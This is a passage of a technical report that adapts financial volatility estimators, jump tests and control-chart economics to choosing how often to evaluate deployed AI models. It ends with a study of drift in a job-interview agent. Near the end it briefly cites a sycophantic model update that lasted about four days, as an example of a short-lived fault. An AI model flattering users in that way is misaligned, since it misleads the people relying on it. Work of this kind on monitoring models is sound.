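Pre-averaging reduces the noise before squaring price changes. It takes the difference between the average price over one short stretch of time and the average over the next. The true price changes little within a stretch, while independent noise largely averages out. The economist squares these smoothed changes, adds them up, rescales the total to allow for the smoothing and subtracts a small correction for the remaining noise. In the data on earnings announcements in *Warp speed price moves* (2026), this correction was about a tenth the size of the figure it corrected.

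Longer windows remove more noise but also average out more of the real price movement. An average of k prices has a noise variance of a²/k, while the true price's movement within that window has variance σ²Tk/n. The two are equal when k = (a/σ√T) × √n, or 12 seconds in the example, so the window should grow with the square root of the number of prices. *Pre-averaging estimators of the ex-post covariance matrix in noisy diffusion models* (2026) calls this balanced pre-averaging and finds that it gives the best rate of convergence, which is n^(−1/4) for the variance of a single price. The user still has to choose the constant in front of √n.

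*Inference from high-frequency data* (2026) describes pre-averaging as the most general of the noise-robust approaches, because it applies to many estimation problems. Once pre-averaging has smoothed the prices, an economist can apply other statistics to them, including tests for sudden jumps.

A realised kernel extends the correction for neighbouring returns to more distant ones, so it can also handle noise that lasts for several prices. It starts with ordinary realised variance and adds the covariances between returns one step apart, two steps apart and so on, with weights that fall from one to zero. The negative covariances cancel the extra variance from the noise. Because the weights fall gradually, the estimator is consistent, unlike the one-step correction.

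Liu and colleagues note that, in large samples, the realised kernel behaves like the two-scale estimator when it uses Bartlett weights and like the multi-scale estimator when it uses cubic weights. It therefore converges at rates of n^(−1/6) and n^(−1/4) respectively. With Parzen weights, it always gives a positive estimate of variance, which estimators that rely on subtraction do not guarantee.

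### The signature plot

An economist can check for noise without assuming a model by drawing a signature plot, which shows average realised variance, usually over many days, against the sampling interval. If prices contained no noise, the line would be level, because every interval would estimate the same variance. With independent noise, the line is level at long intervals and climbs steeply as they shorten. For the share in the example, it would be at twice the true variance at five minutes and six times at one minute. The shortest interval an uncorrected sum can safely use is the one just before the line starts to climb.

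Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2007), in *Frequency of Observation and the Estimation of Integrated Volatility*, drew these plots for two of the busiest markets in the world, using 2005 prices. The safe interval was only 15 to 20 seconds for the dollar-euro exchange rate. For ten-year US Treasury notes, it was two to three minutes on ordinary days and about 40 seconds on days with scheduled economic news. The researchers attribute the shorter interval on news days to heavier trading, which reduces the noise. Volatility was also higher on those days, which by itself makes a given amount of noise matter less.

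With a simple realised kernel, the safe intervals fell to between two and five seconds for the currency pair and to 30 or 40 seconds for the notes. Such short intervals are possible because these markets have very little noise. The average gap between buying and selling prices was about 0.01% for the currency pair. If the only noise came from trades bouncing between the two prices, its standard deviation would be half that gap, nearly thirty times smaller than in the worked example. Other sources would add to it.

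A signature plot shows bias but not random error, which may differ greatly between two intervals on the level part of the plot. The plot can rule out intervals that are too short, but choosing among the rest also requires an estimate of the variance.

### Whether anything beats five-minute sampling

Many economists skip these calculations and sample every five minutes. *High frequency market microstructure noise estimates and liquidity measures* (2009) lists 5, 10, 15 and 30 minutes as the typical choices. Zhang objects that sparse sampling makes the choice of which prices to keep arbitrary. The theory suggests that the more elaborate estimators should perform much better, but real noise may not satisfy their assumptions.

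In the largest comparison, Liu and colleagues applied up to 398 estimators to each of 31 assets, including shares, currencies and interest-rate futures, using prices from 2000 to 2010. Estimators clearly needed some protection against noise. For Microsoft shares, realised variance calculated from every recorded price was on average more than three times as large as the other estimates.

The true variance of a day's prices is unknown even afterwards, so the researchers compared each estimate with a substitute, the squared price change over the following day. A single squared change is very noisy but nearly unbiased, and volatility usually changes little from one day to the next. Over about 2,500 days, the better estimators should be closer to these squared changes on average. The researchers also used a statistical procedure that limits the chance of even one false finding among hundreds of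 comparisons.

On average, 185 of the 398 estimators were significantly worse than five-minute realised variance. With more precise substitutes for the true variance, nearly two-thirds were worse, and only ten-year US Treasury note futures, one of the most heavily traded assets in the study, had any estimator that was significantly better. The 2015 journal version, which covers over 400 estimators, reaches the same overall conclusion.

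These results support five-minute sampling less strongly than they appear to. The 398 estimators included combinations that the researchers expected to do badly, such as methods designed for very fast data applied to 15-minute returns. The simple estimators did best with returns of one to five minutes, and the noise-correcting ones with returns of one to five seconds. Five-minute realised variance was not among the ten highest-ranked estimators for any type of asset, though the rankings alone cannot rule out chance. A test may also fail to find a better estimator because it lacks the power to detect one.

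Bowers and Heaton (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Competing High-Frequency Estimators of Quadratic Variation*, found evidence that the problem was low statistical power. They developed a more sensitive test of squared error, which detected a difference between two estimators 74% of the time in one of their simulations, against 33% for the older test. They then applied both tests to 50 heavily traded New York shares from 2010 to 2018. At the 5% level, the older test found no method significantly better than five-minute sampling for any share. The new test found that pre-averaging with a 300-second window was significantly better for 15 of the 50. Five-minute realised variance was biased upwards for 45 of the shares.

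The two studies also measured error differently. Liu and colleagues penalised underestimates more than overestimates, which favours estimators that are biased upwards. Bowers and Heaton penalised both equally. Someone who fears underestimating risk might reasonably prefer Liu and colleagues' measure.

Bowers and Heaton's study is the better guide to squared error, but it covers only one kind of asset. For 35 of its 50 shares, the best-performing method showed no significant advantage. Five-minute sampling is a reasonable default for prices with little noise, but a bad choice for the share in the worked example, where it roughly doubles the estimated variance. A signature plot or an estimate of the noise will show whether five minutes suits a particular series.

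### Finding a jump in noisy prices

Realised variance measures the total movement over a period, but not whether the price moved a little at a time or all at once. Economists care about the difference because jumps, such as those after unexpected news, create risks that are hard to hedge. Detecting jumps is the problem in financial econometrics closest to detecting a sudden change in a model's behaviour.

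A well-known test by Lee and Mykland divides each return by an estimate of the volatility at that time, then finds the largest scaled return of the day. The scaling keeps a busy hour from looking like a series of jumps. The volatility estimate multiplies the sizes of neighbouring returns instead of squaring each one, so a single jump is multiplied by an ordinary return and has little influence on the estimate.

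The threshold must rise with the number of returns tested. With 78 five-minute returns in a day, a threshold of two standard deviations would produce, on average, three or four false detections on a day without jumps. To keep the chance of any false detection near 5% for the whole day, the threshold must be about 3.5 standard deviations, or about 4.8 with 23,400 one-second returns.

Noise makes it harder to find small jumps. At very short intervals the returns are almost entirely noise, so the usual test needs modification, as *Fact or friction* (2026), the newly posted text of an article that Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij published in 2014, explains. Their solution is to pre-average the prices before applying the test. The worked example shows how much this can help:

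- With one-second returns, a jump has to be about 1% of the price to reach the threshold.
- With five-minute returns the figure is again about 1%, because the true price moves more in the meantime.
- Comparing the average of 21 one-second prices with the average of the next 21 brings it down to about 0.3%.

The last figure applies to a jump that falls between two blocks of prices. A jump in the middle of a block affects only part of that block's average, so it shows up less clearly. Averaging also makes the time of the jump less certain, because the evidence comes from a 42-second window.

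Slow sampling also causes the opposite error. A price that falls quickly but continuously for three minutes can look like a jump in five-minute data. Christensen and colleagues therefore took each five-minute interval in which the test had found a jump and compared the supposed jump with the largest price change between consecutive trades. If no single change comes close to the size of the jump, the price probably moved in many small steps.

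Other tests pool evidence from the whole day instead of relying on the largest return. One compares an estimate of variance that includes jumps with one that largely excludes them, and treats a large gap as evidence of jumps. *Warp speed price moves* calculates both estimates from pre-averaged prices to study how share prices react to company earnings.

A different version, by Aït-Sahalia and Jacod, raises the size of each return to a high power, such as the fourth, and adds up the results. It then repeats this with returns over intervals twice as long. If the price moves continuously, the longer returns have twice the variance, so their fourth powers are four times as large on average. There are half as many of them, so the second sum is about twice the first. If the price jumps, the jump dominates both sums, so their ratio is close to one.

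*Adaptive Test for Jump* (Ma and Feng, 2026) combines this ratio test with the largest-return test. In their simulations, the ratio test is stronger when there are many small jumps, and the largest-return test is stronger when there are a few isolated ones. An economist rarely knows in advance which to expect, and running both tests and reporting the better result would produce more false findings.

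Ma and Feng prove that the two tests are independent of each other in large samples without jumps. They convert each p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no jumps, into a score that becomes very large when the p-value is small. They average the two scores and convert the average back into a p-value. If one test gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other gives 0.6, the combined p-value is about 0.002, so a weak result in one test does not hide a clear signal in the other. In their simulations, the combined test did well against both patterns of jumps and was typically the best choice overall.

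Ma and Feng's version for noisy prices uses averaging in both tests. The theoretical thresholds become accurate only slowly as the data grow, and noise makes this worse. In the simulations, they therefore set the thresholds with a double bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples data to estimate how often false findings occur. Noise also makes extra data less useful for detecting many small jumps. In their theory, using 16 times as many prices reduces the detectable jump size to a quarter without noise, but only to half with noise.

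## Applying the finance results to model scores

The monitor's equation, yₜ = θₜ + εₜ, has the same form as the economist's, with a model's true level in place of a share's true price. Nobody appears to have applied realised variance or its noise-correcting successors to a deployed AI model's scores, so worked numbers with no named source are again original to this report. The closest work is Zhang and Esposito's *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which fitted a related statistical model to human ratings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews.

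The finance results apply most directly to the drift rate q, the variance of the unpredictable change in the true level over one week. A monitor needs an estimate of q because q determines how quickly an old score goes out of date.

### Why summed squares exaggerate movement

Suppose a model passes about 60% of tasks and its true pass rate typically moves by 2 percentage points a week, so q is 0.02², or 0.0004. A monitor runs 100 new tasks a day and adds up the squares of 28 successive daily changes in the score.

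The noise in one batch has variance 0.6 × 0.4/100, or 0.0024. Each change contains the noise of two batches, so noise adds 28 × 2 × 0.0024 = 0.134 to the sum. Four weeks of real movement add only 4 × 0.0004 = 0.0016. The total is 0.136, or 0.034 a week. Its square root gives an estimated weekly movement of 18 points, nine times the real movement.

Testing less often reduces the error. One batch of 100 a week gives an estimate of about 7 points, and one batch of 700 a week, which uses as many tasks as the daily schedule, gives about 3. In general, if v is the noise variance of one batch and h is the interval in weeks, the summed squares per week come on average to

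q + 2v/h

Doubling the sampling interval halves the bias for an economist, who cannot change v. A monitor can add the skipped tests to the next batch, which also halves v and so cuts the bias to a quarter.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use a measure of movement that isn't corrected for noise. They studied models that predict whether borrowers will repay, and defined a model's "reliability volatility" as the average absolute change in two accuracy measures from one period to the next. Noise probably had little effect in their experiment, which divided 1.35 million loans into yearly groups. With batches of 100 tasks, the same kind of measure would average 5.5 points for a model that never changed.

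Noise also matters little when the real changes are large. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases in four families of open-weight chat models on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points between one release and the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation with no real change. The squares of the real change and the noise add, so removing the noise would leave roughly √(8.0² − 2.2²), or 7.7 points. The 2.2-point figure is only a rough estimate of the noise, because the simulation treats all results as independent although the researchers reused the same questions. These were also new public releases, some larger than their predecessors. The scores of a model that keeps its name and version would normally move less, which makes the correction more important.

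### Taking the noise back out

If the noise variance v is known, the simplest correction is to subtract 2v from the sum for each change. In the daily example, this subtracts 0.134 from 0.136, and the result is right on average. But the random error in the sum is about 0.044, nearly 28 times the real movement of 0.0016, so the corrected figure would be negative about half the time.

With daily batches of 100, the subtraction also requires a very accurate value for v, because an error of 1.2% is enough to double the estimate of q or reduce it to zero. With weekly batches of 700, the error would have to be 58% to have the same effect.

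A monitor could easily make an error of that size by using p(1 − p)/m, the formula for newly drawn tasks, when every batch contains the same tasks, and would then subtract too much. Repeat runs give the right figure. Published noise estimates may not help, because they can measure something else. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines noise as the variation in a benchmark score across the last saved versions of a model in one training run. Those versions have different weights, so a monitor would count some of that variation as real change.

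Noise makes consecutive score changes negatively correlated, as it does with price changes, which provides another way to correct for it. The correlation is −0.49 in the daily example, close to the −0.50 that pure noise would give, and −0.32 with weekly batches of 700. The simple correction uses the products of consecutive changes and needs no outside estimate of the noise, but over 28 days it still leaves a random error more than 20 times the real movement.

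A signature plot shows the problem before any correction. The table gives the points for two such plots, for a model whose true score moves by 2 points a week. A monitor with a long daily record can draw the plot for batches of 100 by keeping every second score, then every seventh, and so on. The other plot requires new data because its batches grow with the sampling interval.

| Interval | Apparent weekly movement, batches of 100 | Apparent weekly movement, 700 tasks a week |
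|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18.4 points | 18.4 points |
| 2 days | 13.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 1 week | 7.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 2 weeks | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 4 weeks | 4.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 8 weeks | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |

With batches of 100, the plot is still falling at eight weeks, so the uncorrected measure isn't safe at any practical interval. The monitor can instead find q by extrapolation. The squares per week equal q + 2v/h, so plotting them against 1/h gives a straight line that meets the vertical axis at q. *Analysis of Realized Volatility in Two Trading Sessions* (2013) fits the same curve to Japanese share prices. The fitted curve shows some remaining bias at five minutes, especially in afternoon trading, although the plots seem to level off at five to ten minutes. A plot that looks flat may therefore still be too high. For a monitor, the main difficulty is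 at long intervals, since a year contains only six full eight-week changes.

Averaging each week's seven daily scores before comparing weeks corresponds to pre-averaging in finance. It reduces the noise variance to that of a 700-task batch, but it also removes about a third of the variance from real movement, because the level moves during the week. After subtracting the noise variance, the monitor has to divide the remaining variance by 0.67 to recover q.

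### Fitting drift and noise together

Subtraction works badly on daily scores because it gives every daily change equal weight, and those changes are almost entirely noise. The evidence of slow movement lies in longer comparisons, such as one month's scores against the next. A local-level model uses these comparisons efficiently. It is a statistical model in which a hidden level takes random steps and each observation adds noise:

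- θₜ₊ₕ = θₜ + ηₜ, where the step ηₜ has variance qh
- yₜ = θₜ + εₜ, where the noise εₜ has variance v

For any trial values of q and v, a procedure called the Kalman filter works through the scores in order:

1. It starts with an estimate of the level and the variance P of that estimate's error.
2. By the next batch the level has had time to move, so the variance grows to P + qh.
3. The new score should differ from the old estimate by an amount with variance P + qh + v.
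4. The estimate moves towards the new score by a fraction (P + qh)/(P + qh + v) of the difference, and its variance shrinks by the same fraction.

If q is too small, the differences in step 3 will be larger than predicted and will keep the same sign for long stretches. If q is too large, the estimate will respond too much to noise and the differences will tend to alternate in sign. Maximum likelihood finds the pair of values that best fits the whole series. In the example, the filter eventually moves the estimate by one-seventh of the difference after each daily batch of 100, and by 64% of it after each weekly batch of 700.

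With equally spaced batches and an unknown starting level, this fit is the same as the maximum likelihood method for noisy prices. Xiu (2010), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation of volatility with high frequency data*, proved that the price method, which treats volatility as constant, still works when volatility varies, and that it then estimates the average over the period. This suggests a monitor could fit a single q to a record with both quiet and busy months, but the proof requires a price that moves without jumps and a very large number of observations.

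The next table shows each method's typical error over one year, as a percentage of the true q, with 700 tasks a week on every schedule. The errors for the case where both variances are unknown are estimated with a formula from *High frequency market microstructure noise estimates and liquidity measures*. The figures for the fitted methods are large-sample approximations, so they are rough for the longer intervals.

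| Interval and batch size | Uncorrected sum | Known noise subtracted | q and v fitted together | q fitted, v known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, 100 tasks | 8,400% | 770% | 39% | 38% |
| 1 week, 700 tasks | 180% | 58% | 45% | 36% |
| 2 weeks, 1,400 tasks | 59% | 40% | 54% | 37% |
| 4 weeks, 2,800 tasks | 45% | 44% | 70% | 43% |

The uncorrected sum works best with a long interval between tests. Subtracting the known noise removes the bias but not the extra random error, so the corrected sum also works better with less frequent tests, though the effect is weaker. When v is known and q is fitted by maximum likelihood, daily, weekly and fortnightly batches work almost equally well. If v is also unknown, daily batches are better than monthly ones, because a few large batches contain little information about their noise.

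The two-scale estimator also works for model scores. With a year of daily scores and a slow scale of 28 days, its error would be about 40%, close to that of the fitted model.

### What a dozen batches can show

Many monitors will have less than a year of daily tests. Suppose twelve weekly batches of 700 tasks give a best estimate of 2 points of movement a week. If the noise variance is known and the scores follow the pattern predicted by the statistical model, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 4.3 points. With batches of 100 tasks, it runs from zero to 7 points, so the same best estimate is compatible with both a perfectly stable AI model and a very unstable one.

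The best estimate of q is also often exactly zero. If the level moves by 2 points a week, this would still happen about a third of the time with batches of 100, and less than one time in ten with batches of 700. Conversely, a perfectly stable model would give a positive estimate about a third of the time. Those figures apply when the starting level is unknown. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component*, showed that the behaviour of the estimate for a stable series depends crucially on how the statistical model treats the starting level.

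Ecologists have had the same difficulty using this kind of model to separate real changes in animal populations from counting errors. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015) simulated 200 series of 100 observations at each of several noise levels. The estimates were worst when the noise was much larger than the real movement between observations, which is when researchers most need the method. The local-level model still had some of these problems when the noise was ten times the movement. In the monitoring example, with daily batches of 100, the noise is about 6.5 times the typical movement between batches, but with weekly batches of 700 it is slightly smaller than the movement.

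Knowing the noise variance improved the estimates. In 29.6% of simulations of a slightly more complicated model, the estimated levels were at least 50% less accurate than they could have been. That share fell to 5.0% when Auger-Méthé and colleagues fixed the noise variance at its true value. They also cite evidence that taking several counts per survey can help more than extending the series of surveys. Economists have no equivalent of these repeat counts, but a monitor who runs each task more than once in a batch already has them.

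Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions about q and v, did not solve the problem. With vague assumptions, the estimates were no longer zero but were still often wrong, which made the failure harder to notice. A monitor with a dozen batches should report the whole interval for q and check whether the implied schedule would still be reasonable at both ends.

### Where scores differ from prices

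Noise biases a measure of movement, because squaring makes both positive and negative errors positive, but it doesn't bias an average, where the errors tend to cancel. Most people monitoring a model want to know its current score level or whether its score has recently dropped, and they can answer both questions by comparing averages. The average of 28 daily batches of 100 has a noise standard deviation of 0.9 points, and adding more batches can only reduce it. For these purposes, testing more often doesn't make the answer worse, however short the interval.

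A monitor can also reduce the noise itself by using larger batches or reusing the same tasks. Reusing tasks might cut the variance of a single result from 0.24 to 0.08, which would lower the apparent weekly movement in the daily example from 18 points to 11. Neither step removes noise from conditions that a whole batch shares, such as a busy spell. If these conditions add independent noise to each batch with a standard deviation of 3 points, the apparent movement with weekly batches of 700 rises from 3.3 to 5.4 points. If a busy spell lasts through several batches, their errors are no longer independent, so a local-level model would count some of the noise as drift, as the price methods do.

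The noise-robust estimators in finance were designed for far more data than model monitors have. A trading day, for example, gives 23,400 one-second returns, while a year of daily evaluations gives 364 score changes, about as many as six minutes of one-second prices. A good estimate of the noise therefore matters more to a monitor than the choice among the more advanced estimators.

The largest difference may be the way models change. A level that wanders by 2 points a week has a q of 0.0004, and so does a level that stays still except for steps of 10 points, up or down, at random about once every 25 weeks. Over the eleven weeks spanned by twelve weekly batches, the second model would have no step nearly two-thirds of the time. The data would then correctly show a stable model but give no warning of the next step. The evidence so far favours steps. Chauvin and colleagues looked only for sudden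 shifts and flagged about one per endpoint every 14 months. Zhang and Esposito found that their estimate of drift in the agent's overall score fell to zero once they let the level jump at a few dates.

A step is hard to distinguish from a fast but gradual change when there are few batches, just as it is when prices are sampled infrequently. *Fact or friction* reports that the share of price movement wrongly attributed to jumps grows as sampling becomes less frequent. A decline in scores spread over six days would look like a sudden step to someone who tests once a week. A monitor who knows the date of an update can let the level jump on that date and estimate q from the remaining batches. For unannounced changes, the monitor needs a rule for detecting steps, because a drift rate averages over them.

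Finally, price data costs almost nothing to collect, while evaluations cost money to run. Zhang, Mykland and Aït-Sahalia (2003), in *A Tale of Two Time Scales*, object to sparse sampling partly because "it goes against the grain to throw away data". A monitor should likewise use every score already collected, but skipping a future test saves money that could pay for a larger batch later. Aït-Sahalia and Mykland's advice to sample as often as possible doesn't account for the cost of each observation, so a monitor can't use it to decide how many evaluations to run.

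The familiar advice to sample less often therefore applies to a monitor who measures movement by adding up squared changes, especially without correcting for noise. It does not apply to estimates of the current level, and the reason for it largely disappears once a statistical model accounts for the noise. Any other argument for testing less often has to be based on the cost of each batch and how quickly its result goes out of date.

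## Choosing the interval between evaluations

Testing costs money, and so does relying on an out-of-date score. The best interval is the one that makes the total of the two costs as small as possible. Zhang and Esposito derive it for a level that wanders slowly, and industrial statisticians have studied the same trade-off for sudden faults since the 1950s. (The dollar figures below are illustrative unless a source gives them, and calculations with no named source are again original.)

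### When the level wanders

Just after a batch, the monitor's estimate of the true level has an error with variance P₀. The level then keeps moving, which adds q to the variance every week. Over an interval of h weeks, the variance averages P₀ + qh/2.

Zhang and Esposito treat the cost of relying on an estimate as proportional to this variance. If κ is the weekly cost of one unit of variance and c is the cost of a batch, the total cost per week is

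c/h + κ(P₀ + qh/2)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. If the batches are precise, P₀ hardly depends on h, and setting the derivative to zero gives c/h² = κq/2. The best interval is therefore

h* = √(2c/κq)

Suppose the level typically moves by 2 percentage points in a week, and an estimate off by 2 points costs $150 a week in bad decisions. Then κq is $150. If a batch costs $300, the best interval is √(2 × 300/150) = 2 weeks. The table leaves out κP₀, which is the same for every interval when batches are precise.

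| Interval | Batches, per week | Out-of-date scores, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | $600 | $38 | $638 |
| 1 week | $300 | $75 | $375 |
| 2 weeks | $150 | $150 | $300 |
| 4 weeks | $75 | $300 | $375 |
| 8 weeks | $38 | $600 | $638 |

If a batch costs $1,200 instead of $300, the best interval doubles from two weeks to four. It falls to one week if a batch still costs $300 but the level typically moves twice as far in a week. Continuous testing would be best only if batches were free or the level moved infinitely fast.

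Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%. This helps because q is usually uncertain. In the earlier example, twelve weekly batches of 700 tasks gave an estimate of 2 points of movement a week, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 4.3. With κ unchanged, the best interval between evaluations could be anywhere from about one to five weeks. Evaluating every two weeks would put the total 31% above its minimum if the true rate were 4.3 points a week, and 45% above if it were 0.8.

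The cost of uncertainty, κ, is harder to estimate than the cost of a batch. Zhang and Esposito calculate it from the number of sessions a week, the cost of a failure and the curvature of the failure rate, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the level moves. If the score is itself a pass rate, the failure rate falls in a straight line as the score rises, so the curvature is zero. A monitor then has to estimate κ from the costs of two wrong decisions, repairing a model that was fine and leaving a faulty one alone.

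The formula also weights an error of 4 points four times as heavily as an error of 2. This poorly describes, for example, a contract that requires 95% accuracy, where a small movement matters a great deal near 95% and hardly at all elsewhere. Zhang and Esposito present the formula as a monitoring rule rather than a full solution to the firm's problem, because real repairs are costly and a firm can make only a limited number.

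### What noisy batches change

When batches are noisy, the best estimate of the level draws on earlier scores as well as the latest one. A longer interval makes those earlier scores older, so the estimate is worse even just after a batch. If v is the noise variance of a batch, Zhang and Esposito's formula for the remaining uncertainty is

P₀ = (√((qh)² + 4qhv) − qh)/2

Adding qh/2 gives a simpler expression for the average variance over the interval, ½√((qh)² + 4qhv). The optimal interval has no simple formula in this case, but it is easy to find numerically and is always shorter than the one given by the square-root rule.

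The difference is small in the example. If each $300 batch has 700 new tasks and a noise standard deviation of 1.9 points, the best interval falls from 2 weeks to 1.9. If the same $300 buys only 100 tasks, with a noise standard deviation of 4.9 points, the best interval falls to 1.3 weeks, but keeping to 2 weeks would cost less than 5% more. Noise has a much larger effect on the total cost, which rises from $300 a week with perfect batches to about $400 with 700 tasks and $660 with 100.

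If the noise is much larger than the movement between batches, the best interval is approximately

h* = (2c/(κ√(qv)))^(2/3)

The price of a batch then matters more. Quadrupling it makes the best interval about 2.5 times as long, not twice as long.

### When the level jumps

Now suppose that the level stays still except for sudden drops, which arrive at random λ times a week. Each drop costs L a week until somebody finds it. If every batch reveals any drop that has already happened, the average drop goes unnoticed for half an interval. The cost per week is

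c/h + λLh/2

and the best interval is

h* = √(2c/λL)

For example, an 8-point drop in a model that handles 5,000 requests a week causes 400 extra failures a week. At $12.50 per failure, L is $5,000 a week. Suppose one such drop occurs each year, which is close to the average rate of flagged changes that Chauvin and colleagues found across commercial endpoints. If each batch costs $300, the best interval is about 2.5 weeks. The total cost then averages $240 a week, half for the batches and half for failures that occur before the drop is detected.

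The two square-root rules have the same form because the expected cost of not testing grows in proportion to the time since the last batch in both cases. If a model both drifts and jumps, the two costs add, and the best interval is √(2c/(κq + λL)), or 1.6 weeks with the figures from both examples. However, a drift rate estimated from a record that contains jumps already includes their effect, so adding a separate term for jumps would count them twice.

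The rule for jumps applies to faults that last until somebody finds them. If faults disappear on their own after d weeks, never testing costs λLd a week, while testing at the best interval costs λLh*, so testing is worth the money only if d is longer than h*. In the example, $300 batches aren't worth running to catch faults that last less than 2.5 weeks, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update, which lasted about four days. A $5 test that reliably detected the same fault would be worth running, because its best interval is just over two days.

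### Tests that can miss a change

A batch will not always reveal a drop. Its power is the probability that it does, and if every batch has the same independent chance, the average number of batches needed is 1/power. The first comes half an interval after the drop on average, and each further one takes a full interval, so the average delay is

h/2 + h(1/power − 1) = h(1/power − 1/2)

With a power of 50%, the delay is one and a half intervals, three times as long as with a perfect test. Putting this delay into the cost formula gives a best interval of

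h* = √(c / (λL(1/power − 1/2)))

The next table uses the same yearly $5,000-a-week drop and $300 batches.

| Power of each batch | Best interval | Average delay | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 weeks | 1.2 weeks | $240 |
| 80% | 2.0 weeks | 1.5 weeks | $294 |
| 50% | 1.4 weeks | 2.2 weeks | $416 |
| 20% | 0.8 weeks | 3.7 weeks | $721 |

Someone monitoring a model with a weak test should run the test more often than they would run a stronger one, but they will still detect changes later and pay more. Paying for a stronger test may be better.

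The formula for the delay holds only under two conditions. The monitor has to compare each new score with a baseline from before the drop, not just with the previous batch. The test also has to cover the behaviour that changed, or its power is zero and evaluating more often will not help.

### The factory version of the problem

Manufacturers make the same decision when they sample from a production line. They plot the average of each sample on a control chart, and staff look for a cause whenever a point falls outside set limits. In 1956, Duncan showed how to choose the sample size, interval and limits together to roughly maximise average net income. Statisticians call this approach the economic design of control charts. Duncan assumed that production continues while staff look for the cause, and he did not count repairs as a cost of using the chart.

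Thirty years later, Lorenzen and Vance proposed a formula that they said would work for every control chart. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) describes the formula, which covers a full cycle in which the production line runs well, a fault appears, a sample reveals it, and staff find and repair the cause. The formula adds up the expected costs of production, false alarms, repairs and sampling over the cycle, then divides the total by the cycle's expected length.

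The full formula uses an exact value in place of the "half an interval" above. When faults arrive at random, the average wait from a fault to the next sample is about λh²/12 longer than h/2. In the AI example, the difference is less than two hours, so h/2 is accurate enough.

False alarms add to the cost of each batch and so lengthen the best interval. If a batch costs c to run and has probability α of raising a false alarm, which costs F to investigate, its effective cost is c + αF. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and $1,000 per investigation, a $300 batch effectively costs $350, and the best interval for a test that always detects a change rises from 2.5 weeks to 2.7.

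*An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) derives a formula that covers both missed faults and false alarms. When production runs are long and catching a fault is worth far more than a false alarm costs, it simplifies to the rule for weak tests with c + αF in place of c. Compared with exact solutions, the approximate interval was about 2% too short when the interval was a fifteenth of the average time between faults, and 16% too short when it was half that time. Even in the second case, the paper's measure of loss was only 1% worse. In the AI example, the interval is about a twentieth of the time between drops, so the approximation should work well.

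Other industrial results follow the same pattern. Zempléni, Véber and colleagues (2004), in *Control charts*, calculated the cheapest designs for faults of random size and applied their method to data from a Portuguese pulp and paper plant. When they assumed faults were four times rarer, the best sampling frequency fell and the total cost roughly halved. The square-root rule also predicts that the cost halves, because the lowest possible cost is √(2cλL). In the numerical examples of *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012), the best interval rises with the cost of sampling and becomes arbitrarily short when sampling is free.

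Lorenzen and Vance's general formula has a flaw that affects some of the most useful charts, those with memory, which combine the latest sample with earlier ones to make small changes easier to find. The formula uses the average time to an alarm for a chart that has just started, but a chart with memory already includes data from earlier samples when a fault occurs. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi found errors of up to 20% in the formula's costs for charts based on moving averages. They argue that the same flaw affects CUSUM, a chart that adds up deviations from a target over successive samples. In Zempléni and colleagues' calculations, CUSUM cut total costs by 5% to 25% for faults of a fixed size.

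They recommend simulating the whole cycle many times instead. In their examples, the costs estimated from 10,000 simulated cycles were within 0.2%, on average, of those estimated from 100,000. A monitor who uses a rule with memory could do the same, starting with the square-root interval and trying shorter and longer ones.

Unlike most factories, an AI model has no known good state that repairs can restore, and an unannounced change can improve its behaviour as well as harm it. Improvements reduce the average value of L, but finding them may still be useful.

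### How fast one deployed agent changed

Zhang and Esposito measured the drift rate of Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video interviews with job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara conducted between roughly 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 roughly fortnightly batches. They scored nine aspects of each interview, such as response time, audio quality and conversation structure.

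The researchers averaged the nine marks into one index, adjusted it for differences in strictness between reviewers, and fitted a local-level model. They expressed movement in standard deviations of the index across individual recordings. Because the firm released new versions of the agent to applicants on three dates, the researchers also fitted models that let the level jump freely on chosen dates, so that those jumps did not count towards the drift rate.

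| Where the level may jump freely | Typical weekly movement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 |
| At the three releases | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 |
| At the releases and in late May | 0.000 | 0 to 0.151 |

The second row shows the movement in the index that cannot be explained from the firm's own records. It is no smaller than the figure in the first row, because most of the movement happened between batches with no release in between. A firm that tested the agent only after its own releases would have missed most of the changes.

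Zhang and Esposito then estimated how long a batch stays useful. The typical error in their estimate of the index would be 0.18 standard deviations four weeks after the last batch, 0.25 after eight weeks and 0.30 after twelve. After about five weeks it would reach 0.20, the size of the largest change they saw around a release, and the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened. Given the 95% interval for the drift rate, the five-week figure could be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks.

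### One step in late May

The five-week figure depends heavily on a single event, a rise in the index of about 0.34 standard deviations between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. The rise came seven weeks after the most recent release. The firm might have changed a setting that its code records do not cover, the supplier of the underlying model might have updated it under the same name, or the mix of applicants might have shifted. A second, stricter reviewer also joined on 21 May, so the exact size of the rise depends on how the index is adjusted for reviewers.

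When the researchers let the level jump in late May as well, the estimated drift rate fell to zero, and the remaining scores were consistent with an index that did not move between releases. The five-week estimate therefore becomes a range. If the drift rate is zero, uncertainty never grows and the last batch stays useful until the next jump, but at the upper limit of 0.151 it stays useful for less than two weeks.

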